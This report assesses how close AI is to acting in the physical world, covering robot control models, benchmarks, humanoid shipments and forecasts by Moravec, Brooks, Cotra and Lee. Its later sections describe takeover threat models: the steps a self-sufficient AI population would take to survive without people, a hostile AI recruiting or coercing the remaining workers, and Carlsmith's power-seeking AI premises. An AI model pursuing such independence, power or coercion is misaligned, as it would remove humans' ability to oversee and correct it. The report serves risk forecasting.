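1. An image encoder cuts the camera picture into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers.
2. The model splits the instruction into words or parts of words and turns those into numbers too.
3. A transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, processes both sets together, so that it can connect the word "cup" with the patches that show the cup.
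4. The model puts out a small movement.
5. Lower-level software converts the movement into commands for the motors. The camera takes a new picture, and the loop starts again.

For a single arm, the movement at time $t$ can be a list of seven numbers:

$$a_t = (\Delta x,\ \Delta y,\ \Delta z,\ \Delta\phi,\ \Delta\theta,\ \Delta\psi,\ g)$$

The first three shift the gripper in space, the next three rotate it, and $g$ sets how far it opens.

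Language models produce tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so a designer has to make these numbers look like tokens or add a different output. Google DeepMind's RT-2, a VLA model from 2023, divides the range of each number into 256 steps and treats each step as a token. If the model picks step $k$, counting from 0, one way to recover the movement is

$$a = a_{\min} + \frac{k + \tfrac{1}{2}}{256}\,(a_{\max} - a_{\min})$$

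For example, if the allowed shift runs from −5 cm to +5 cm, step 200 means moving about 2.8 cm forward. Some later models, such as π0 from the company Physical Intelligence, generate a short sequence of continuous movements at once, which makes the motion smoother.

To train a VLA model, people usually operate robots by remote control while a computer records the pictures and the movements. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the recorded movement when it gets a similar picture and instruction. Designers often start from a network trained on images and text from the web, so the model may recognise objects that never appeared in the recordings. But it still learns movement mainly from the recordings, which are expensive. OpenAI once closed its robotics team because of the cost of robot data, according to Huxiu's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026).

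### Robots under the control of a language model

In September 2026, experiments showed that a model could do some of this work without special robot training. An OpenAI employee connected GPT-6 Astra to a cheap robot arm and some paintbrushes and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, calls the result after five iterations "astonishingly good". Huxiu describes another experiment, in which a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University gave Astra a video of a person doing a new task, and the model did the task with a robot arm on its first attempt.

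Astra does not control the motors itself. It looks at the camera picture and decides where the gripper should go, and conventional software works out the joint angles. If $f(q)$ is the gripper position that results from joint angles $q$, and $x$ is the position Astra asks for, the software solves

$$f(q) = x$$

for $q$. Engineers call this inverse kinematics, and they were doing it long before language models existed.

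The division of labour suits slow tasks that tolerate small errors. In tests reported by Huxiu, Astra put a red block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, but fitted a round puzzle piece into its recess in 2 of 20. Twenty attempts are too few to give precise success rates, but the gap is much too wide to be luck. Fitting the puzzle piece requires fine control of contact and force, which is hard to achieve by looking at pictures and naming positions.

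Speed is another obstacle. In one attempt to have Astra directly control a four-legged robot's walking, the model had to issue 50 commands per second, or one every 20 milliseconds. It could not reason that fast, and the attempt lasted five seconds.

The largest of these tests on real hardware is Ember-0, from the robotics company XDOF. A two-armed robot attempts 16 tasks 30 times each, including using tools, finding a hidden pen and handling cloth. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6% of attempts. Two months later GPT-6.2 Astra reached 41.2%, according to ifeng's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). Each score comes from 480 attempts, so chance can't explain a rise this large. The newer model also tied a knot in a rope and unfolded a T-shirt, which no AI had previously managed on this test. Earlier models had failed to unfold the T-shirt in all 143 valid attempts.

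XDOF expects the test to become too easy for models before long. Still, at 41.2% the robot failed more often than it succeeded, and useful work requires a much higher success rate because a job such as clearing a kitchen takes many steps. If a robot succeeds at each step with probability $p$ and can't recover from a mistake, its chance of finishing $n$ steps is $p^n$. At 95% per step, it would finish a ten-step job only about 60% of the time. A robot that notices its mistakes and tries again will do better.

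Ember-0 measures reliability more than the ability to cope with an unfamiliar place. Testing that ability requires changing the surroundings. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) does this with a simulated humanoid and ten household and industrial tasks. Each model gets five practice episodes per task and may keep only the notes and code it wrote. It is then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. This is close to a robot's first day in someone's home, although a simulation only approximates contact and friction.

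### How many humanoids there are, and what they do

Manufacturers are shipping humanoid robots without waiting for them to become more competent. Counterpoint Research (2026), a market research firm, counted more than 22,000 shipped in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026) reports that over 16,000 more shipped in the third quarter, bringing the nine-month total above 38,000.

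These counts are uncertain. TechNode (2026) gives about 19,100 for the same half-year, while a Chinese industry committee counted more than 40,000 from China alone (Tao and Zhang, 2026, *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*). Estimates for the market leader, AgiBot, also differ. Counterpoint gives about 9,700 robots, and TechNode gives about 8,400.

The disagreement over how the robots are used matters more. Counterpoint found that over 60% went to entertainment, research and the production of training data, 19% to service and guidance, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses and logistics. TechNode puts industrial and commercial applications above 70%. These figures may be compatible if "commercial" includes robots rented out for performances, which Counterpoint describes as a common use in China. By Counterpoint's figures, only about 4,000 of the humanoids shipped in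 those six months went to factories and warehouses.

Shipments are therefore a poor measure of how much access robots give AI to the physical world. A shipped robot may perform a rehearsed routine on a stage, or spend its days in a research laboratory under human control, producing recordings. Waymo has far fewer vehicles than there are humanoid robots, but its fleet provides half a million paid rides a week on public roads.

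### Which channels are open

How much competence an AI needs to cause harm depends on the kind of harm, which a single rating for physical access would hide. A self-driving car that misunderstands a road closure can kill someone because it is heavy and fast, and more skill would make it safer. The risk of accidents therefore depends mostly on the number and power of the machines under AI control, and poor competence raises it. A deliberate attempt to keep power stations running without people would need robots that succeed at physical tasks nearly every time, so poor competence would make the attempt more likely to fail.

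The table rates access and competence separately. "Open" means AI systems use the channel routinely without a person approving each action. "Partly open" means they do so only in certain places or for certain tasks, and "closed" means they can't use it outside demonstrations.

| Channel | What the AI sends | What makes the physical change | Access in late 2026 | Competence in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
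| Networked systems and equipment | Commands, clicks, typed text | Controllers wired to motors, valves and switches | Open for ordinary online systems; partly open for industrial equipment | High with software; little evidence for general-purpose models running industrial plant |
| People | Instructions, persuasion, payment | The person | Open, though people can refuse | Good at single requests; weak at managing a business for months |
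| Specialised machines | Routes, targets, lists of experiments | Cars, drones, laboratory equipment | Partly open: Waymo carries passengers in 14 cities but has paused driverless freeway rides | High in routine driving; unreliable around construction zones |
| General-purpose robots | Gripper positions or small movements | Joint controllers and motors | Partly open: tens of thousands shipped, mostly for shows, research and training data | Low to moderate: 41.2% on Ember-0, double the score of two months earlier |

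## Which gate is harder to pass

Virk estimated that full general-purpose AI was possibly decades away and that a full interface with the physical world was ten years away at most. Since 2018, general-purpose capability seems to have advanced faster than physical capability. GPT-6 Astra learns unfamiliar games and helps prove theorems, but its successor failed more than half of its attempts at a set of robot tasks. However, AI was already running the cooling in Google's data centres when Virk wrote, so physical access can't be the harder gate in every sense. Which gate is harder depends largely on whether "interface" means a working connection to one machine or the physical skill of a person.

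### Why generality looked harder in 2018

Connecting an AI to a machine is a well-defined task. The engineer knows which commands the machine accepts, what data its sensors produce and what counts as success, and can test the connection until it works. If an AI has to operate a valve, a drone and a microscope, three teams can each build an interface for one of them, and nobody has to design one that works for every machine.

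Much of the hardware already exists, too. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, lists parts that robot makers now borrow from other products (*Getting Robots Deployed at Scale*, 2025). Smartphones made cameras, GPS chips and motion sensors cheap, and electric scooters did the same for strong motors and batteries. The $3 motor-control processors from household appliances outperform the main computers of robots from 15 years earlier.

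People can also change the world to suit a crude machine. Brooks's September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* describes how soft packaging and suction-cup grippers developed together, so warehouse robots can now grab parcels quickly without anything like a hand.

None of these shortcuts helps with generality. A developer can't prepare an AI for a task nobody has thought of yet, and a hundred narrow programs that each do one task can't do the next task. The system has to apply what it learned on other tasks to the new one. The neural networks of 2018 were bad at this, which is why Virk expected general-purpose AI to need a third wave of methods.

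General-purpose capability needed less of a break with existing methods than Brooks supposed. On 1 January 2018, he forecast that a generally agreed "next big thing" in AI would emerge no earlier than 2023. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) counts language models as that thing and admits that he had no idea in 2018 what it would be. Google researchers had already published the crucial method, the transformer, in June 2017. Language models are arguably still second-wave AI in Virk's terms, since they are neural networks trained on data.

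The argument that generality is harder is flawed, even by what people knew in 2018. It compares the easiest kind of physical access, one machine at a time, with the hardest kind of intelligence, which can handle any task. Intelligence is also fairly easy to build one task at a time, as decades of chess programs show. A fair comparison would be between a general mind and a body that can do any physical job. Roboticists who made that comparison mostly concluded, contrary to Virk, that the body is harder to build.

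### Moravec's paradox

Moravec's paradox, named after the Carnegie Mellon roboticist Hans Moravec, is the observation that abstract reasoning is comparatively easy for machines, while the perception and movement of a small child are very hard. The usual citation is *Mind Children* (Moravec, 1988), but he set out the evidence more briefly in 1991.

*The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) recounts that by 1965 programs could prove theorems and solve calculus problems about as well as college freshmen. In the early 1970s, researchers at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and robot arms to their computers. The best programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely. By 1991, Carnegie Mellon had built desk-sized computers that played chess at grandmaster level, but robotics could still produce only a complex and unreliable machine for moving the pieces.

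Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so large parts of the brain are well organised for it. Rational thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. People do it badly, but they had no competition until computers arrived, so they didn't notice. Moravec estimated that the average computer of 1991 was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow reasoning such as chess, and a million times less capable at perception and movement.

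Brooks (1990), in *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, drew a similar lesson from the timeline of evolution. Single cells appeared roughly 3.5 billion years ago and the first vertebrates about 550 million years ago, while writing is less than 5,000 years old. He concluded that language, expertise and reason are "all rather simple" once an animal can move around and sense its surroundings well enough to survive.

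How long a trait took to evolve is a shaky guide to how hard it is to engineer. By Brooks's own dates, photosynthetic plants appeared a billion years after the first cells, yet solar panels now convert sunlight more efficiently than leaves do. Evolution also wasn't directed toward reasoning, so reasoning may have appeared late only because few animals had a use for it.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan goes further, arguing in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody has ever tested the paradox empirically and that it can't predict which problems will be hard for AI. He thinks it describes what AI researchers find worth working on. His complaint is fair if the paradox is treated as a general law. Researchers ignore tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as sorting a short list of numbers, and tasks that are hopeless for both. That leaves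 tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other, and a rule based only on those will seem more reliable than it is. But machines did fail with the blocks and the chess pieces, whether or not the evolutionary explanation is right.

### Reasoning without a body

Moravec and Brooks both made a further claim, that robotics was the road to general intelligence. It has fared worse than the paradox.

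Moravec expected programmable "universal robots" that could clean bathrooms and cook from fresh ingredients to arrive between 2000 and 2010. Robots that learned from reward and punishment would follow by 2020, and robots that rehearsed tasks in simulation by 2030. Between 2030 and 2040, engineers would join these robots to reasoning programs that the conventional AI industry had been improving separately. He complained that a medical program of the day might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle, and he did not expect reasoning programs to acquire common sense without the earlier work on robots.

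Language models learned a great deal about bicycles and antibiotics from text alone, while household robots that can cook a meal are still missing. Hans Moravec, after whom Moravec's paradox is named, expected the robots to come first.

A lack of computing power does not explain the delay. Moravec estimated that imitating a whole brain would take ten trillion operations per second. A single modern AI chip far exceeds that, yet robots have not acquired the skills.

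In 1990 Brooks considered a rival reading of the evolutionary record, in which symbols were the key invention and AI researchers could skip the "early morass" and start with symbolic reasoning. He rejected it because robots built on symbols performed worse than robots built up from simple reactions. He also predicted that symbols without physical grounding would fit a robot's sensors and motors badly.

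In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, the cognitive scientist David Kirsh replied that creatures without concepts are limited in what they can do. He argued that some kinds of perception, learning and control either require concepts or are computationally simpler with them.

Evidence from robots now supports both Kirsh and Brooks. Web-trained networks help many robots recognise unfamiliar objects, as Kirsh would have expected. But GPT-6 Astra, using a robot arm, easily put a block into a bowl and nearly always failed to fit a puzzle piece. The mismatch Brooks warned about appears in tasks that depend on contact.

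### Why hands are especially hard

Brooks's 2025 essay gives a more specific reason for expecting physical skill to lag. It concerns data.

He describes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, she tries again with her fingertips anaesthetised. She repeatedly fails to pick up a match, fumbles with the one she eventually gets, and takes about four times as long. A hand has about 17,000 touch receptors that respond to light pressure, including about 1,000 in each fingertip.

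Brooks then argues that learning from large amounts of data worked so well for speech, images and language because engineers first put the data into a form that drew on how people hear, see or write. Speech recognition, for example, uses signal processing developed for the telephone network, which had to preserve whatever a listener needs. People have no comparable technology for recording, sending and playing back touch. Companies such as Tesla and Figure were training humanoids mainly on video of people at work, which contains no touch data.

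Brooks also doubts that robots are learning the right thing. They usually learn a policy, a rule that maps current sensor readings to the robot's current action, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it as they go. He expected the first profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away.

Brooks has a commercial interest, since his company Robust.AI sells wheeled warehouse robots that compete with humanoids for investors' money. He has also built and sold more humanoids than most of his critics, and the data problem he describes is real. But touch may not be indispensable. The woman with numb fingertips did light the match, though she could still feel forces through her muscles. Driverless cars use radar and laser ranging to make up for cameras that are worse than human eyes in some respects, and hands might use similar substitutes.

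The robot results of autumn 2026 don't settle which gate is harder to pass. GPT-6.2 Astra unfolded a T-shirt, but Benjie Holson, a colleague whom Brooks quotes, had already explained why cloth is a forgiving material. A robot can fold towels and T-shirts with a hand that only opens and closes, an error of one to three centimetres does no harm, and a camera can show whether the grip is good. A robot that could button a shirt or pick a coin out of a pocket, reliably and at a useful speed, would be better evidence against Brooks.

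### The predicted order and the actual one

The forecasts of Virk, Moravec and Brooks can now be compared with events.

| Forecast | Predicted date | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Virk (2018): mini-version of general-purpose AI | A few years | Passed |
| Virk (2018): full general-purpose AI | Possibly decades | Disputed, but broad cognitive ability arrived within eight years |
| Virk (2018): AI that interfaces fully with the physical world | A decade at most, so by 2028 | Not reached |
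| Moravec (1991): universal robots for factories and some homes | 2000–2010 | Not reached |
| Brooks (2018): an agreed "next big thing" in AI | 2023–2027 | Language models, 2023 |
| Brooks (2018): laboratory robot that can get around almost any US home | Not before 2026 | None by July 2026, by Brooks's account |
| Brooks (2018): dexterous robot hands generally available | 2030–2040 | Not reached |

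Brooks's forecasts have held up best, partly because of how he phrased them. A prediction that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year can't be proved wrong by a delay. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he also dismisses most humanoid demonstrations as theatre, because the "homes" in the videos are film sets with wide clear walkways and no people in them. His former company has put 55 million cleaning robots into real homes, so his opinion on how robots handle clutter deserves some weight.

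Virk's decade has two years left to run, and Gate 2 as he defined it would need very fast progress to open by then.

The cognitive results also need careful interpretation, because matching experts on prepared tasks is evidently easier than doing their jobs. In February 2026, Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* noted that GPT-5.2 had matched industry experts on GDPval, OpenAI's collection of realistic tasks from many occupations, while the economic effects of AI remained muted. Even so, general physical competence is behind general cognitive ability, since no robot comes close to matching skilled manual workers on a comparably wide range of tasks.

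### One machine or any machine

The two sides could be reconciled if Virk's ranking held for connecting AI to particular devices but failed for human-level physical skill. The claim that it fails for physical skill fits the evidence well. The ranking does hold for Google's cooling system, but it may not hold for other devices.

Driverless cars have been slow to develop, even though a car is only one kind of device, with a steering wheel and two pedals, and engineers worked out long ago how to let a computer operate them. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks recalls a 1987 talk that showed a car driving itself on a freeway outside Munich. He first rode in a forerunner of Waymo's cars in 2012. In 2026, nearly four decades after the Munich demonstration, Waymo still had to take its cars off freeways because of construction zones.

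The slow part was handling the street, which contains cyclists, police officers, fallen branches and drivers who ignore the rules, and where a mistake can kill someone. The number of devices therefore matters less than the variety of situations a device will encounter and the harm an error can do. A device is easy to connect in controlled surroundings, but operating it well elsewhere can require a good deal of general understanding, so Gate 2 starts to depend on Gate 1.

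That dependence has become more visible since general-purpose models arrived. GPT-6 Astra can operate ordinary software without a special interface. Better models have also improved robots, since much of the difficulty of tidying an unfamiliar kitchen is knowing what the objects are and what to do next. At present, general intelligence is helping physical skill more than the reverse, although Moravec and Brooks expected physical skill to lead to general intelligence. How far general intelligence can improve physical skill is the main uncertainty in forecasts of when AI could manage without people.

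### Cotra's six milestones

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, has proposed a way to track both gates by asking what would happen to an industry if its people vanished. In a 2026 post for Planned Obsolescence, she defines three levels:

- Adequacy is the first point at which machines can produce anything at all in a sector without people.
- Parity is the first point at which removing the AIs would slow the sector more than removing the people.
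- Supremacy is the first point at which removing the people would raise output.

Suppose that a sector produces $Y$ with people and AIs working together, $Y_A$ with only the AIs and $Y_H$ with only the people. The definitions then become

$$\text{adequacy: } Y_A > 0 \qquad \text{parity: } Y_A > Y_H \qquad \text{supremacy: } Y_A > Y$$

Machines have not reached adequacy in farming. Without tractors and other machines, yields would probably fall by well over 90%, but without people they would fall by 100%, because no one would operate the machines. In chess, machines have reached supremacy, so a person who teams up with a chess program can only make its play worse.

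Within a sector, the order of the three levels follows almost entirely from logic. Parity implies adequacy, since output can't be less than zero, and supremacy implies parity as long as the AIs weren't making things worse. The order in which sectors reach these levels is a forecast. Cotra applies the levels to AI research and AI production, the two sectors she expects to set the pace for the rest. AI research is the work of improving the models. AI production covers everything physical that goes into making and running them, including chips, chip factories and power plants.

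| | AI research | AI production |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Within a couple of years; she would not be totally shocked if it had already happened | After AI research supremacy |
| Parity | Perhaps a couple of years after adequacy | After production adequacy |
| Supremacy | Within another year | Last of the six |

Cotra thinks that the systems at the end of the research column would learn new skills, such as robot operation, mining and semiconductor manufacturing, from orders of magnitude less data than today's models need. Reaching the production milestones would then mainly require installing AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to operate. So she too expects the physical gate to open last, but more because installation and construction take time than because of a separate scientific obstacle. Brooks's argument about touch applies here, because even a model that learns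 efficiently has to collect the relevant data with real hands if nobody has recorded it.

It is hard to tell when AIs become adequate at research. Planned Obsolescence points out that no company would hand its research to AIs as soon as they were only just able to do it. Cotra suspected that teams of agents working alone would get stuck within weeks, but she conceded that tens of thousands of them might eventually make some progress while writing a lot of terrible code for years. The only way to test this would be to remove the people for a long time. A factory that ran unattended for a month would be easier to recognise.

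### What self-sufficient AI would have to do

Self-sufficient AI, the milestone that Cotra prefers to AGI, is more demanding. In Planned Obsolescence she describes what surviving without people would involve, assuming hardware like today's:

1. Robots keep the electricity on. They inspect, repair and eventually replace the equipment in power plants and the grid, and look after the buildings that house the chips.
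2. The AIs make more copies of themselves on the chips they have, by compressing themselves into smaller models or making their code more efficient. These savings run out.
3. Robots mine very pure quartz from specialised mines, and factories turn it into silicon wafers.
4. Lithography machines etch the wafers into chips. Other robots put up new data centres and power plants.
5. Over the longer run, the AIs find substitutes for materials that become scarce, adapt to the heat and pollution that their own industry causes, and protect themselves against events such as geomagnetic storms.

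Bare adequacy in AI production, as Cotra defines it, would not be enough to keep up the number of working chips. If a fraction $\delta$ of $N$ working chips fails each year, factories have to make more than $\delta N$ chips a year for the number to grow. With ten million chips and a 10% failure rate (invented figures), that means more than a million new chips a year. A robot-run industry that made 50,000 a year would meet Cotra's definition, but its number of working chips would fall.

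The milestone depends on deployment as well as ability. An AI might be capable of running a power station, but if people had always run the power stations, there might be no robots in place when they were needed. Cotra considers this an advantage of the definition. She expects AI companies and their suppliers to automate as soon as they can, and she thinks anyone who expects otherwise has a substantive disagreement with her about the future.

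In January 2026, she thought that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. She also stressed that people should put safeguards in place before then, since AIs might control the world while still relying on humans for physical work.

### Cotra and Lee on how long it will take

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has written about self-driving cars and delivery robots for years, thinks Cotra's date is far too early. The two debated it for the magazine *Asterisk* in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* Lee put the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at less than 10%. His median was 50 years, and he gave a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens.

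Cotra and Lee agree that today's humanoid robots aren't very useful, but they disagree about why. Cotra suspects that the AI controlling them isn't good enough. If so, better AI would almost immediately make the robots that factories already ship much more valuable. Lee suspects that the robots' bodies fall short of human ones. Human hands have a dense sense of touch and very fine control, and a human body can work for decades in varied conditions and heals when it is cut.

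One way to tell these explanations apart is to have a person control the robot remotely. If the person can do a job that the robot's own AI can't, the body is good enough. For folding towels and T-shirts, the AI was clearly the limit, since operators had been doing it through robots for some time. Scores on the Ember-0 robot test also doubled within two months because of a better model, which supports Cotra. For lighting a match, Brooks's evidence suggests the body is the limit, because the operator can't feel what the robot's fingers are touching. So Cotra and Brooks are probably each right about some jobs, and a self-sufficient AI would need to do all the essential ones.

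Repair is Lee's other worry about bodies. He imagines a robot that works for a week before a motor in its elbow wears out and it has to go back to the factory. The effect on a fleet that must repair itself is simple to work out. If a robot runs for $w$ hours between breakdowns and each repair takes another robot $r$ hours, the share of robot labour left for everything else is

$$1 - \frac{r}{w}$$

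If robots break down every 40 hours and each repair takes another robot ten hours, repairs use up a quarter of the fleet's time, not counting spare parts. If each repair takes 40 hours, the robots have no time for other work. Machines can be much more durable than this. Brooks mentions that one of his Sawyer robots logged 35,236 hours in an Oregon factory, about four years of continuous running. But Sawyer had no legs, and Brooks says nobody has yet made jointed fingers tough enough for industrial use.

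Lee's third reason concerns tacit knowledge, the know-how that workers never write down. He asks how long the rest of humanity would need to restart the chip factories if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving only the machines and the textbooks. He thinks it might take decades, since thousands of people in Taiwan know which settings keep a particular machine from going wrong. Cotra answers that companies will train AI on this knowledge because doing so is profitable, and that future AIs may be good enough at trial and error to rediscover the rest.

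Her first answer is convincing for the chip factories themselves, where demand for AI chips already exceeds supply, but it is weaker further up the supply chain. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, pointed out that the process uses thousands of other components, and that there may be less incentive to automate the production of each one. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to cover these cases. Her forecast therefore depends on lasting learning, the ability that the models of early 2026 most clearly lacked. The AIs would also have to learn before their spare parts ran out.

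### Delivery robots and driverless taxis

Lee generally expects delays because he has watched useful machines spread slowly. Six years before the debate, he visited Starship, whose wheeled robots deliver lunch along pavements. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company is now far larger, but its robots are still rare in most places. Lee doesn't know exactly why; he guesses that the cause is some mixture of repairs, human labour and thin profit margins.

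Brooks draws a different lesson from Waymo, which still needs people to handle what its software can't. Ten years ago the software handled about 99% of cases correctly, and nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%. Brooks lists three groups of people who fill the remaining gap: customer agents, remote staff who tell a car what to do when its software can't resolve a situation, and gig workers who shut doors that passengers left open. When much of San Francisco lost power in December 2025, cars at dark traffic lights sent so many requests for human confirmation that a backlog formed and stationary Waymos blocked junctions. An AI population without people would have to handle such situations without this help.

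These are good reasons to distrust a forecast that goes straight from a working demonstration to universal use. Brooks makes the same point. He says software typically takes 20 years or more to spread, even though it costs almost nothing to copy, and hardware takes longer. The technologies that reshaped the world economy, he says, needed over 50 years of large-scale use to do so.

But lunch delivery is a poor model for the AI industry because it has low margins and operates among the public, while a chip factory is a closed site with enormous profits at stake. Cotra, in Planned Obsolescence, doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the ability existed. Waymo's expansion has also been speeding up. In July 2026 Brooks expected it to reach ten major American cities by the end of the year, and it was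 operating in 14 by September.

Manufacturing growth matters at least as much as the starting point. Cotra asked Lee whether it would be right to extrapolate if everyone agreed that the robots were good enough and production doubled every year. Lee largely agreed for manufacturing and cost, but not for repairs. At the rate of the first nine months, makers will ship about 50,000 humanoids in 2026. If that number doubled every year, they would have built about 100 million in total by 2036, the low end of what Lee thinks it would take to replace human workers. He estimates that getting there from a good prototype would take 10 to 20 years. Much of their disagreement is therefore about whether a good prototype exists yet.

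Cotra also considers a route that does not need humanoids. Very intelligent systems in a data centre might direct people and robots in laboratory work and design tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee did not rule this out but thought such a new technology could take decades. He drew a comparison with birds, which aeroplanes outdo in some ways, though nobody knows how to build a machine that has a bird's energy efficiency and can land on a branch. Some of the probability in Cotra's forecast comes from this route, so slow progress in humanoids would lower her estimate less than it would lower the estimate of someone who considered only robots.

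### How many people AI still needs

Cotra and Lee both expect a weaker milestone to come earlier, in which AIs run everything but some people still do physical work, wearing cameras and taking instructions through earpieces. They differ on how many people that would take. Cotra thinks it plausible that thousands could be enough alongside millions of robots. Lee thinks it would take far more, possibly tens of millions, because the jobs left for people are scattered across the world. If a robot does 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, somebody still has to be there to do the last 1%.

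Cotra guesses that the current AI population depends on tens of millions of people. She would like researchers to map the whole chain of AI production, work out how many people it could lose without affecting the AIs, and track how many it still needs over time. Nobody appears to have done this. The number of people needed would be more informative than the date of full self-sufficiency, because the risk changes well before that number reaches zero. Once a few thousand people are enough to sustain the AIs, a hostile AI could try to recruit or coerce them.

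Cotra and Lee both said that better robotic hands and more humanoid robots in the next two or three years would change their minds. Cotra would also count specialised machines that take over more steps in chip factories and power plants, but those would not sway Lee much. He expects companies to automate 95% to 99% of a job with cheap specialised robots and hire a person for the rest, an arrangement that could last indefinitely. He considers humanoids a better indicator because a machine that can replace a person in one job after another might eventually replace the last human worker.

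Lee said that a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would suggest he was wrong. Shipments are rising fast, but a robot that can dance on a stage may still be expensive to repair. Testing his view would require data on how many hours humanoids work between breakdowns and how many customers order more of them after the first year.

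## How the gates combine into a judgement of danger

Judging the overall danger requires a rule for combining the measurements of each gate. Virk's rule was that all four gates must be open for AI to be dangerous. The opposite rule is that there are several routes to disaster, and one open route is enough. The same measurements can therefore look reassuring under Virk's rule and alarming under the other.

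If $A_1$ to $A_n$ are the gates, the chance that every one of them opens is

$$P(\text{all}) = P(A_1)\,P(A_2 \mid A_1)\cdots P(A_n \mid A_1,\dots,A_{n-1})$$

where the bar means "given that". If the routes are independent, so that the state of one reveals nothing about the others, and each is open with probability $p_i$, the chance that at least one is open is

$$P(\text{any}) = 1 - (1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_n)$$

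Suppose, for illustration, that four independent gates each have a 50% chance of being open by some date. If disaster requires all four to be open, the chance of that is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. The chance that at least one is open, which is what matters if any single gate is enough for disaster, is 93.75%. For all four to be open with that probability, each gate would need a probability above 98%, so in this example the choice of rule matters more than most disputes about a single gate.

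Real dangers usually combine the two rules. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), experts generally worry about two broad paths to catastrophe: people weaponising very powerful AI and people losing control of it. Either path would be enough, but each has several steps that must all happen.

### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith analysed the loss-of-control path for AI systems with three properties: they outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion; they make and carry out plans; and they understand reasonably well what they would gain by having power over people. He gave each of six premises a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

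| Premise (by 2070) | Probability, given the earlier premises |
|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will but still look worth deploying | 40% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
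| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| 6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe, meaning it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% |
| **All six** | **about 5%** |

Neither of this report's two gates is a premise in Carlsmith's argument. He required an AI to excel at some powerful set of tasks, which is less than full generality, and he did not require robots. Physical access comes in indirectly, through premises 4 and 5, because an AI can't do a trillion dollars of damage or disempower humanity without affecting the world somehow.

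Carlsmith told readers not to put too much weight on the numbers. When he assigned low and then high probabilities to every premise, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. By May 2022 he had raised his central estimate to more than 10%. He also described 5% as a lower bound for disasters of this kind, since some could happen even if one of the premises were false, for example if a company deployed a dangerous system by accident.

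Conditional probabilities let a reader update the estimate when an early gate opens. If premises 1 and 2 become certain, the probabilities of the other four multiply to about 10%. AI agents already plan and outperform nearly everyone at mathematics, so a reader who now considers the first two premises settled should start from 10% before changing any of the later probabilities.

A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the version Carlsmith posted on a forum for discussion, objected that a 5% risk means 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen, which seemed like a lot. But a low probability for a specific chain of events is not overconfident in itself, since people are rightly very confident that most detailed predictions will fail. The objection holds only if disaster is the normal result of building such systems and survival needs a special explanation.

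### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk since the 2000s, thinks this way of estimating misleads people. In 2016 he named it the multiple-stage fallacy, in which a person splits an event into stages, gives each a moderate probability, and multiplies them to get a number that is too small.

His main example was the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance at each stage, which makes about a 2% chance of passing all six. By the following March, Trump had passed four. Silver's method then implied a 25% chance of winning the nomination, but prediction markets put Trump's chance at 74%.

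Yudkowsky identified three errors:

1. People multiply the probabilities that the stages have today, when they should ask how likely each stage would be if all the earlier ones had happened. Even those who know this rarely change their minds enough about a surprise they have only imagined.
2. They overlook other ways of reaching the outcome.
3. They avoid extreme probabilities, so adding stages can push the total as low as anyone likes.

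The first error is particularly important for AI gates, because they probably share causes. Imagine two kinds of world, equally likely. In one, AI methods turn out to work on nearly everything, and each of four gates has a 90% chance of opening. In the other, progress stalls and each has a 10% chance. These numbers are invented, but they keep the chance for each gate at 50% overall, as in the earlier example. The chance that all four open is now

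$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.9^4) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.1^4) \approx 33\%$$

This is five times the 6.25% calculated by assuming the gates are independent. The first gate has a 50% chance of opening, but if it opens, the world is probably the favourable kind, so the second gate's chance rises to 82%. If the earlier gates have all opened, the third has an 89% chance and the fourth 90%. Multiplying 50% for every gate therefore badly underestimates the combined chance, even though 50% is correct for each gate considered separately.

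The two gates in this report seem to share a cause, since better general-purpose models have also made robots more capable. But better models don't directly fix worn-out motors or a missing sense of touch, so the gates are less closely linked than those in the invented example.

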